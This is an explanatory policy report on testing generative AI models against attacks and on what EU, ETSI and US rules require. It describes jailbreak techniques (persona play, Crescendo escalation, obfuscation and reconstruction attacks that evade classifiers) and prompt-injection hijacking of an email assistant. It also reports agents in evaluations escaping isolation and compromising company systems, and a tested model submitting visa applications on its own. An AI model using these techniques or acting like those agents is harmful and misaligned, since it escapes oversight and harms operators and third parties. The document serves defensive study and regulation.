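# Security testing of generative AI models: which attacks regulators can reasonably require developers to test

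## Models, systems and the attacks made on them

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in reply to an input. Some companies sell access to them over the internet, others publish them for anyone to download, and many more build them into search engines, programming tools and office software. Security testing of a model means attacking it to learn whether an outsider or a malicious user could make it do harm, such as revealing a customer's records or explaining how to make a weapon. Many of the methods come from ordinary software security, but some of those methods do not carry over because of the form in which a language model takes its input.

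### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, appends it and starts again. Anything the model is supposed to take into account must be in that sequence.

A bank might buy access to a general-purpose model and use it to build an email assistant that can read incoming mail, look up accounts, draft replies, and send or forward messages. When a clerk asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant's software combines the bank's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the clerk's request and the emails into one long text. The bank wrote the instructions and employs the clerk, but the emails can come from anyone who knows the address.

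Developers label these parts and train models to rank the bank's instructions above anything an email contains. But the labels enter the same stream as the rest of the text, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by how a passage sounds than by its label. A conventional model also turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, so the word "forward" gets the same list whether the clerk or a stranger typed it. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes a design that rotates the embeddings of data, so that instructions and data differ from the model's first layer onwards. This makes it easier for a model to ignore a planted instruction but does not guarantee that it will.

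A model can disobey its instructions even when no one is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) simulated an email client using Phi-3, a small model, and told it to summarise messages but never act on requests inside them. When a friendly note about a team-building event asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

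To measure the weakness, the researchers inserted harmless questions into texts that a model was only supposed to process. In one case, the model's task is to classify the mood of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model has answered a question it should have treated as part of the text. Their separation score takes the cases in which a model answers the question when it is placed among the instructions, and gives the share of those in which the model does not answer when the question is placed in the data. None of the models they tested scored high, and better prompts or further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The scores are now out of date because the models are old, but the definition has lasted better because it separates the weakness from the skill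 of any particular attacker.

### Why ordinary testing does not look for it

Engineers have dealt with systems that mix commands and data before. Telephone exchanges once took control signals over the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard, Signaling System 7, ended this in the 1980s by giving commands a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from reading the form's contents as a command.

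In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because it leads people to expect the same fix. A programmer can enforce the separation between commands and data in a database, which handles them differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself to keep instructions and data apart. Neither offers a proof, and designs like the rotated embeddings may yet help models separate the two. For now, though, testers have to assume that models can't do so reliably.

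In conventional software, a tester finds faulty code, a programmer repairs it, and the tester confirms that the flaw is gone. A model often has no faulty line to repair, and an attacker whose prompt fails can keep rephrasing it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a practitioners' guide, therefore distinguishes AI security testing from two older practices. Penetration testing probes the software and servers around the model, while performance validation checks that the model gives acceptable outputs for the inputs its makers intend. Only AI security testing simulates attacks on the model itself. The guide recommends that testers run each attack several times and report how often it works, since the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. The bank's assistant could pass both the penetration test and the performance check and still forward a customer's statement to a stranger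 who worded the request the right way.

### Who builds what, and who tests it

A model is the trained network that turns input into output. A system is the product that people use, which combines one or more models with prompts, filters, tools, data access and permissions. The bank's email assistant is a system that uses a model the bank did not make. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) trained the model and supplies it to others, the bank is the integrator, and the clerk is the user.

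Safeguards can sit in the model or in the system around it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. A developer or an integrator can also add a classifier around the model, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The bank can also deny the assistant certain tools, or make a clerk approve each outgoing message. A test result therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these safeguards the testers left on. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to send their attacks through the product's own interface, with the filters, permissions and settings of daily use. This is good advice for the bank, but the developer cannot follow it for every product because it does not know what its customers will build.

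ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides the work similarly. Developers have to security-test every model and system before releasing it. "System operators", meaning organisations that deploy AI in their own infrastructure, have to test before deployment with the developers' support, and developers should share the findings of their own tests with them. The roles can overlap, and the bank would hold both, because the standard counts anyone who creates or adapts a model or system as a developer.

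Under the approach proposed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the bank would not rely on the model's good behaviour at all. The software around the model would treat it as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and check each action against a security policy before the action takes effect. Since an assistant's tasks change from one request to the next, the policy has to adapt to each task, and the paper lists doing this reliably among the open research problems. On this view, a more robust model reduces the work left to the other defences but cannot replace them.

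### What the attacker holds

The standard reference on attacks comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sort attackers on generative models by what they control:

- With query access, an attacker can send inputs to the model and read the outputs, as any customer can.
- With resource control, an attacker can alter something that the model will read, such as a web page, a document or an email.
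- With training data control, an attacker can insert or change some of the examples from which the model learns.
- With model control, an attacker can change the model's parameters (its "weights", the numbers that training has set).

The biggest difference is between query access and model control. A developer that hosts its own model can log what a user sends, limit the number of queries, leave technical detail out of the replies and close the account. These measures don't work against someone who has the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw access. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers but let customers train the model further through a fine-tuning service, which Vassilev and colleagues also count as a form of model control.

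Attackers can develop an attack on an open-weight model, whose internals they can inspect, and sometimes use it successfully on a closed model that accepts only text. A developer's own testers can use the same advantage for defence, approximating the worst case by giving themselves more knowledge than any outsider would have. However, a result holds only for the access that the testers assumed. If a model withstands a thousand hostile queries, that is evidence about what people can do by sending queries, but it doesn't show what someone could do with the weights and a few days of further training.

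### Capability and resilience

The term "red teaming" often covers two kinds of test. A capability test checks whether a model could help someone attack others, for example by finding flaws in a bank's software or guiding the production of a toxin. A resilience test checks whether the model itself withstands attack. Vassilev and colleagues include a map of a model's life cycle that lists evaluations of capabilities and of safeguards separately. The results can occur in any combination, so a model may be skilled at hacking and very hard to manipulate, or poor at hacking and easy to manipulate.

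The term "cyber evaluation" in a developer's summary could refer to a test of the model's own security or of its ability to help carry out attacks, so the two are easy to confuse. If a regulator asks for proof that a model is secure, proof that it cannot write working malware does not meet the request.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse. The danger it poses depends on the model's capabilities as well as its resilience. Suppose that one jailbreak attempt in a hundred succeeds against each of two models, one that can write a clumsy phishing email and one that can find unknown flaws in banking software. Their resilience scores are identical, but the second model is more dangerous. The OWASP guide makes a related point when it tells testers to ask how hard it would be for a user to find the same dangerous content elsewhere. Safeguards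 matter more when a model adds more to what its users could already do, so a failure rate that was tolerable for last year's model may be too high for its successor.

Capability tests also carry a risk. Testers have reason to reduce a model's safeguards, because refusals hide what it can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident at OpenAI involving agents (models that act through software tools) in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

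In hijacking, a third party's planted instructions take over a model, and the possible damage depends more on the system's permissions than on the model's capability. David C equates that damage with the worst an attacker could do if given the system's tools directly. If the bank's assistant can only summarise, a hijacker can falsify a summary, but if it can send mail and look up accounts, the hijacker can do both, even if the model is not very capable.

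### Sorting attacks by what they damage

Security specialists traditionally ask whether an attack harms confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what it should) or availability (it works when people need it). Vassilev and colleagues keep these categories, though they call confidentiality "privacy", and add a fourth for generative models, misuse. In a misuse attack, someone deliberately gets round the owner's restrictions on how a system may be used. The attacker is then the user, and the victim may be someone who has never used the system.

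| Attack | What it damages | What the attacker needs | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Limits on misuse | Query access | A dishonest clerk words a request so that the assistant drafts a fraudulent letter it should refuse to write |
| Hijacking | Integrity, confidentiality, sometimes availability | Control of something the model reads | A stranger's email carries an instruction, and the assistant forwards a customer's messages to the stranger |
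| Data extraction | Confidentiality | Query access | A user gets the assistant to repeat personal details from the developer's training data |
| Poisoning | Any of the four | Influence over training data or a pre-trained component | A phrase planted in web pages that the developer collected makes the assistant misreport every email containing it |
| Model theft | Confidentiality | Many queries, or a break-in at the developer | A thief rehearses on a copy of the model before sending the bank a single email |
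| Removal of safeguards | Limits on misuse | Model control | A fraudster downloads the model, if the bank chose an open-weight one, and trains the refusals out of it |

The attacks differ in who can act against them. The bank can limit what a hijacked assistant can send, but it can do almost nothing about a phrase that entered the model during training, and it may never learn that someone has stolen a copy of the model.

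One technique can also serve several ends, so the headings sort attacks better by purpose than by method. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, which is a worm written in ordinary language. They also describe poisoning that installs a secret word that makes the model comply with any request, which is a jailbreak prepared months in advance. A test plan that tests only one method under each heading will leave gaps.

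The taxonomy is limited as a basis for rules because it is voluntary, sets no legal standard, and does not recommend how much risk to accept. Its index gives each attack a code number, which would be useful to a regulator. However, NIST has acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins in Vassilev and colleagues, so anyone citing the codes should look for the correction first.

Denial of service is the main attack on availability. An attacker can flood the bank's assistant with traffic, or send it an email whose hidden instruction sets off a long and pointless task. Most of the defences are infrastructure, such as spare capacity, quotas and time limits. Whoever runs the servers has to provide these and can test them with conventional methods. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity.

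## What current rules require, and what makes a test duty reasonable

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks in detail, but following it is voluntary. Binding laws tend to require developers to test or protect their models without specifying which attacks to try. The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on attacks, which apply to different products. One requires tests without listing any attacks, and the other lists attacks but does not expressly require tests.

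### The EU's duty to test the largest models

The AI Act's *Article 55* applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable of these models, can spread to the products built on them, and is large enough to affect the EU market significantly, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is this capable once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations).

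Since 2 August 2025, providers of such models have had to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models), and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The testing duty is limited by its stated purpose of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". It clearly covers a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A stranger's email that makes one bank's assistant forward one customer's statement causes real harm, but not systemic harm. The risk could be systemic if the weakness is in the model and every assistant built on it is vulnerable in the same way.

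The Act does not define adversarial testing, so a developer could run only a capability test and call it adversarial testing, without checking whether its safeguards work. But the word "mitigating" makes this reading hard to defend, because a developer can't know that a safeguard mitigates a risk until someone has tried to get round it.

Article 55 sets no pass threshold either. It requires evaluations to follow standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art, but leaves the details to other documents. For now, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Once there is a harmonised European standard, which is a standard the Commission has requested to support the law, following it will create a presumption of compliance for the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission and the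 standards bodies can revise these documents without amending the Act, which helps because attacks change every few months.

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to weaken its refusals. But each signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, so "sufficiently" can mean different things at different companies. Under a separate security commitment, signatories state which attackers they intend to keep out, including outside groups and their own insiders, and protect the model's weights accordingly.

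Nobody could enforce Article 55 for its first year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter more for testing than the article's wording, because the Commission can now ask a developer which attacks it tried and why it left others out. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

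### The list for high-risk systems

Article 15(5) of the Act does list attacks. It requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers have to take measures against the following:

- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates pre-trained components;
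- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

A system is high-risk if it has a use that the Act singles out, such as screening job applicants, or if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product. A bank's AI system for scoring loan applicants is high-risk. The email assistant almost certainly isn't, although it reads strangers' messages and is much easier to hijack. The only provision of the Act that lists attacks therefore doesn't cover the kind of product for which indirect prompt injection is the main worry.

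The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are working out what Article 15(5) means in practice. Their draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. It is not yet a European Standard and may still change. The draft applies to high-risk systems, though other providers can use it too, and it leaves conventional security of servers and software to other standards.

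For each attack on the Act's list, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It also adds a chapter on testing, which the Act leaves out. The chapter covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality and exploitation of the model, and includes red-team tests that combine several methods. Developers must identify which adversarial attacks are relevant to their system and state how much they assume the attacker knows. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a separate threshold for each attack.

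The legal list of attacks is already dated. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, such as noise that misleads an image-recognition system. That definition doesn't fit someone talking a chatbot into misbehaving, so CEN and CENELEC have added definitions of direct and indirect prompt injection and a passage on threats to generative models. The passage is about a page long, compared with about eleven pages of measures against the attacks on the original list. A bank using the draft to secure a language model would find far more guidance on poisoned data than on emails containing malicious instructions.

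### Whether a jailbreak is a cybersecurity matter

It is unclear whether the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) covers jailbreaks, because a user who uses prompts to get past a model's refusals has not broken into a system. Jailbreaks may fall only under the duties to test models and mitigate risks.

The best argument for including jailbreaks is recital 115 in the Act's preamble. According to it, cybersecurity protection against malicious use or attacks should take account of leaks, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft of the model. A jailbreak circumvents safety measures, so on a plain reading the recital covers it.

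A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create a duty that the article lacks. The remedies in recital 115 also suggest that it does not cover reworded prompts. They are securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, and controlling physical and digital access, and none of these stops a paying customer from rewording a forbidden request. The drafters may have been thinking of a thief who obtains the weights and retrains the model to stop refusing.

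Article 15(5) raises a similar problem because it refers to unauthorised third parties, and the bank's dishonest clerk has a login and permission to use the assistant, though not to draft fraudulent letters with it. CEN and CENELEC take the broader view, at least in the draft, by defining direct prompt injection to cover any attacker who gives a system crafted instructions to make it behave contrary to its intended use, whether or not the attacker has an account.

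For the most capable models, the answer matters little, because Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing against systemic risks whatever the attack is called, and Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to mitigate what it finds. The Code of Practice also treats jailbreaks under safety and theft under security. A regulator who wants jailbreak tests can rely on the testing duty and leave the argument about the recital to the courts.

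### A baseline for everyone else

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, covers AI models and systems of any size, including those that individuals make. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. EN 304 223 cites the AI Act only as background reading and contains no statement that following the standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act, so companies follow it voluntarily or because a customer requires it.

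The ETSI standard requires developers to test before release, but most of the detail is only recommended. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Developers should use independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and should treat a major update as a new model and test it again. They should also check that a model's outputs don't let users reconstruct its training data or hidden workings, or give users unintended influence over the system. A developer could therefore meet every testing requirement in the standard by testing a model once, with its own staff and attacks of its own choosing.

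The ETSI standard recommends that developers consider three attacks when they analyse threats: data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but its requirements don't. The standard also requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but it doesn't specify how strong an attack a system must withstand or how often it may fail.

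The ETSI standard is more useful on what to do when testing falls short. Developers who find a threat they can't resolve must tell the organisations that deploy the system, which must then tell their users. Because developers tend to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, the standard also requires them to document where public training data came from, so that they can later check whether a reported attack affected them.

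### The United States

Federal law has no counterpart to Article 55. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials had considered mandatory approval of new models and that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review.

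The White House completed the resulting framework in August. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, its tests measure whether someone could use a model to hack, so they provide little information about how well the model itself resists attack. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had still not published the framework on 10 September.

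In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that AI companies must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. This seemed to impose a binding duty, though it covered incidents rather than tests. The declaration came after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the story. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted that the statement presented this as a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

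It is hard to call that a rule. On 17 October, eight days after the first report, the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due in early February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. A separate regulation, backed by a statute, would make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. But it isn't aimed at AI developers as such, and it was still under White House review in November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

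Six technology companies also signed a White House accord on 29 September. They promised internal controls on their models, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies intend to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and convene the committee by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that such promises can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If the auditors settle on a common set of attacks, a court might ask a developer why it didn't test for them.

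Existing law can also encourage testing indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive practices, and CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* notes that these could include inaccurate claims about safeguards. Developers don't have to claim that their models resist jailbreaks, but those that do should have tests to support the claim.

The states have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a framework describing how they use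 national and international standards, assess risk thresholds and apply mitigations. They must also publish the results of their safety assessments before releasing a new model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A large developer that fails to publish, fails to report or makes materially false statements about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

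California thus lets developers choose their own tests and thresholds but requires them to follow what they publish. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have required rigorous safety checks before release and yearly third-party audits. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting and that it could give the public a false sense of security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California model by requiring large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for the reports.

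| Rule | Binding? | Attacks it lists | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | None | None |
| Article 15(5) of the same Act | From December 2027, for high-risk systems | Poisoning of data or models, evasion, confidentiality attacks, model flaws | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance | Jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, as examples | Each signatory sets its own |
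| CEN and CENELEC's draft | Not yet adopted | Those in Article 15(5), plus prompt injection | A short passage on acceptance criteria |
| ETSI's baseline standard | Voluntary | Data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference | None |
| US federal testing framework | Voluntary | Undisclosed; the tests concern hacking capability | Undisclosed |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes | Access to weights, as an incident to report | Each large developer describes its own |

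Other regulators have been more specific within narrower fields. The European Data Protection Board lists attacks that could expose personal data, and China sets numerical thresholds for the content models produce.

### Five conditions for a reasonable duty

None of these texts explains when it is fair to make a developer test for a particular attack, but together they suggest five conditions. No court or regulator has adopted these conditions as a legal standard, and someone else could draw a different list from the same texts.

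1. Testers can define in advance what counts as a successful attack.
2. The result depends on things that the developer controls.
3. Someone other than the developer can repeat the test.
4. A failure is connected to material harm.
5. A defence exists whose cost is in proportion to that harm.

**Defining a successful attack** makes a test duty enforceable. California can penalise a developer for publishing a materially false claim that its model is robust against jailbreaks, but nobody can show that the claim is false unless the developer has also disclosed what it counted as a jailbreak, how many attempts it made and what access its testers had. Success is easy to define for some attacks. For example, a bank can check its mail log to see whether its assistant forwarded a statement to an outside address. Success is harder to define for a jailbreak, because someone has to judge whether the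 model's answer would help a criminal, and two competent judges may disagree.

**The developer's control** matters because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Newsom made a version of this point in his veto, and Article 55 confines the provider's cybersecurity duty to the model and its infrastructure. But a developer shouldn't be excused from every test because its customers decide how to use the model. A regulator could specify a reference assistant with a fixed set of tools and permissions, put each model into it, and count how often the model follows a planted instruction. The developer is responsible for that result, while a bank that deploys the model controls whether a hijacked assistant can access customers' accounts.

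**Repetition by others** is the condition that the White House framework most clearly fails, since outsiders can't repeat a test when they know neither its method nor its metrics. Article 55 does better because it requires standardised protocols and documented tests. Developers don't need to publish the details, as long as a regulator or an independent tester can run the same attacks under the same settings and get a similar success rate. A full public record of a successful jailbreak would show others how to carry it out, and the AI Act protects the confidentiality of what providers hand over, including trade secrets.

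The **material harm** condition keeps the list of required tests short. A jailbreak that produces an insult and one that produces a workable route to a nerve agent both show that a safeguard failed, but only the second justifies a legal duty. EU law includes this condition through the concept of systemic risk, and California law through catastrophic risk. The condition is harder to apply to hijacking, because the harm depends on the system's permissions, which the developer doesn't set. It is therefore in tension with the condition about control. The reference assistant helps here too, if its permissions resemble those that companies actually grant.

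**A proportionate defence** is the condition most open to abuse. CEN and CENELEC accept that some techniques are immature, and let a provider use alternatives if it can justify them in its documentation. This is sensible, because a law that demanded complete immunity to planted instructions, for example, would amount to a ban. But a generous reading would excuse any provider that writes a persuasive justification. If withholding a dangerous feature or restricting who may use the model counts as a defence, then a defence nearly always exists, and the question becomes whether the harm is serious enough to justify the loss of the feature or access.

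This last condition applies to a duty to *pass* a test, and gives much less reason to excuse a developer from *running* one. The bank still needs to know about a weakness the developer can't fix, because the bank can take away the assistant's permission to send mail. ETSI's requirement to pass on information about unresolved threats fits this reasoning. A regulator could therefore require tests for an attack that nobody can reliably stop, and penalize developers for hiding the results rather than for failing the test.

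### Training to the test

Listing the attacks that developers must test gives them an incentive to train their models to resist those attacks and little else. A model can learn to refuse the exact wording of a known jailbreak and still comply when someone rephrases it, so a regulator that saw only the official result would think the model safer than it is.

Keeping tests secret is one way to stop developers from training on them, which may be one good reason for the White House to withhold its metrics. But when tests are secret, developers can't contest a bad result, and the public can't tell how hard the tests are.

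Regulators would do better to list families of attack rather than individual prompts, and to let testers choose and revise the attacks within each family. The EU texts already partly take this approach. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, which changes over time, and the draft standard has developers work out which attacks are relevant instead of running a fixed set. Regulators could combine this with a small public set of attacks that stays the same from year to year. Testers could use the fixed attacks to check whether a model had become worse at resisting known methods, and the new ones to check whether its resistance extends beyond them. A large gap between the two results would be a sign that the developer had trained the model to the test.

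This does not remove the objection entirely. Independent testers who invent new attacks are expensive and vary in skill, and two teams may get different results from the same model, so comparisons between developers become less exact. That seems acceptable, because an exact comparison on attacks that every developer has rehearsed has little value. Training against listed attacks is still useful, because if a model really does resist a published method, careless and unskilled attackers lose an easy option.

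### Small developers and open-weight models

The second objection is that test duties favour companies that can afford them. Lawmakers have mostly responded with size thresholds. A start-up that fine-tunes a modest model falls well below the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes high-impact capabilities, and California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. For jailbreaks that could lead to mass harm, these thresholds are a reasonable compromise, although computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. California's Department of Technology must reassess the law's definitions every year from 2027.

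The size of the developer is a poor guide to the risk of hijacking. The system's permissions matter more than the model's capability, and the maker of a small model may have spent less on training it to ignore planted instructions. Repeatable tests help small companies, which can run a shared set of attacks instead of inventing their own. ETSI already requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. A company of ten people can manage this if the original developer publishes its method along with its score, so that each customer doesn't have to develop its own method.

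Open-weight developers lose control of a model once people have downloaded it. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, and ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions suit open-source models less well. A fair test for these developers would cover the model as people will receive it, without the filters a hosted service would add, and would take place before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

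## Jailbreaks: getting a model to do what it should refuse

The EU's Code of Practice cites jailbreaking as an example of the pressure that a developer's safeguards must withstand. A developer has to decide what counts as a jailbreak before testing for it.

### What counts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to refuse, but this basic definition is unclear in borderline cases.

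Suppose the bank has instructed its email assistant to discuss only bank business, and a clerk persuades it to write a limerick. Safeguards are measures against harmful use or manipulation, and this rule only keeps staff on task, so breaking it is not a jailbreak. A tester who counted the limerick would include a harmless failure in the reported failure rate.

Suppose someone in the bank's security team asks how criminals steal passwords, and the model explains. If the developer meant the model to answer such questions, this isn't a jailbreak, even though a criminal could have asked the same thing. Critics may disagree with the developer's policy, but attack tests can't settle that dispute. If the policy forbids the answer and the model gives it to anyone who asks plainly, the safeguard has failed without an attack.

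Finally, a clerk gets the assistant to print its system prompt, which the bank wanted to keep secret. The clerk has got past a restriction, but the bank has lost confidentiality, so it makes more sense to test for this along with other data leaks. The leak matters for jailbreaks mainly if the text helps the clerk word the next request.

A jailbreak test needs a written policy to test against. It also needs a way to judge the substance of an answer, because an answer can start with an apology and still include the prohibited instructions, or start with agreement and contain nothing useful.

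### Why universal jailbreaks matter more

A criminal can rarely do much with one forbidden answer. To make a chemical weapon, an amateur would need help obtaining restricted materials, processing them and producing enough of the weapon. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that to turn an amateur into a serious threat, a model would have to give detailed and specific answers to nearly all of their questions. The answers would also have to be reliable, because amateurs can't check the science themselves.

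A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions. Sharma and colleagues define it as a prompting method, possibly automated, that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. In effect, it gives the user the model without its safeguards.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had completed an attack on a simulated company network in just over five hours without human help. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the test ran without the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting in attacks, and the network had no human defenders.

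A jailbroken model may be less capable than one whose safeguards the developer has switched off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent. But *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't rely on it.

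Researchers also define "universal" differently. Anthropic's first contest required one method to get answers to all ten of its questions, whereas Timm and colleagues required a method to succeed on at least 75 per cent of 72 requests in a domain. Two developers could therefore both report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and mean different things.

### How attackers go about it

The main jailbreak techniques are widely known. Business Standard's *Explained* describes users who ask a model to play a character free of the usual rules, or who hide a request in coded language, odd spellings or another language. Others start with innocent questions and gradually move towards a forbidden one. Microsoft researchers used a version of this called Crescendo to get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Attackers can also fill the conversation with invented examples of an assistant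 complying, or add specially constructed strings that undermine the model's safety training.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two further families of attacks that target classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In an obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing chemical names with food names, so that a classifier that checks only the answer doesn't flag it.

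Attackers combine these techniques, and the combinations keep working after any particular wording stops working. Developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues wrote their own, using ideas from papers, code repositories and forums.

### Layers of defence and what they cost users

Developers of hosted models combine refusal training with classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring for signs of abuse, and restrictions or bans on suspicious accounts. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes such a combination for GPT-6 Astra and says it treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively. According to the model's system card, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from flagged users, and it reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer work.

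Monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it can still stop someone who needs fifty, particularly if their failed attempts trigger the classifiers. Account controls work similarly, although a determined attacker can open new accounts.

All of these layers can produce false refusals. A toxicologist, a vaccine researcher and a poisoner may ask about the same substance, and a bank's security team needs to understand the attacks it is defending against. If a developer makes its classifiers stricter, it will stop more attackers but also more legitimate users. Better safeguards can reduce both kinds of error, and OpenAI claims in its safety overview that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. But with safeguards of any given quality, a developer still has to choose how many legitimate users to turn away.

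### What better classifiers achieved

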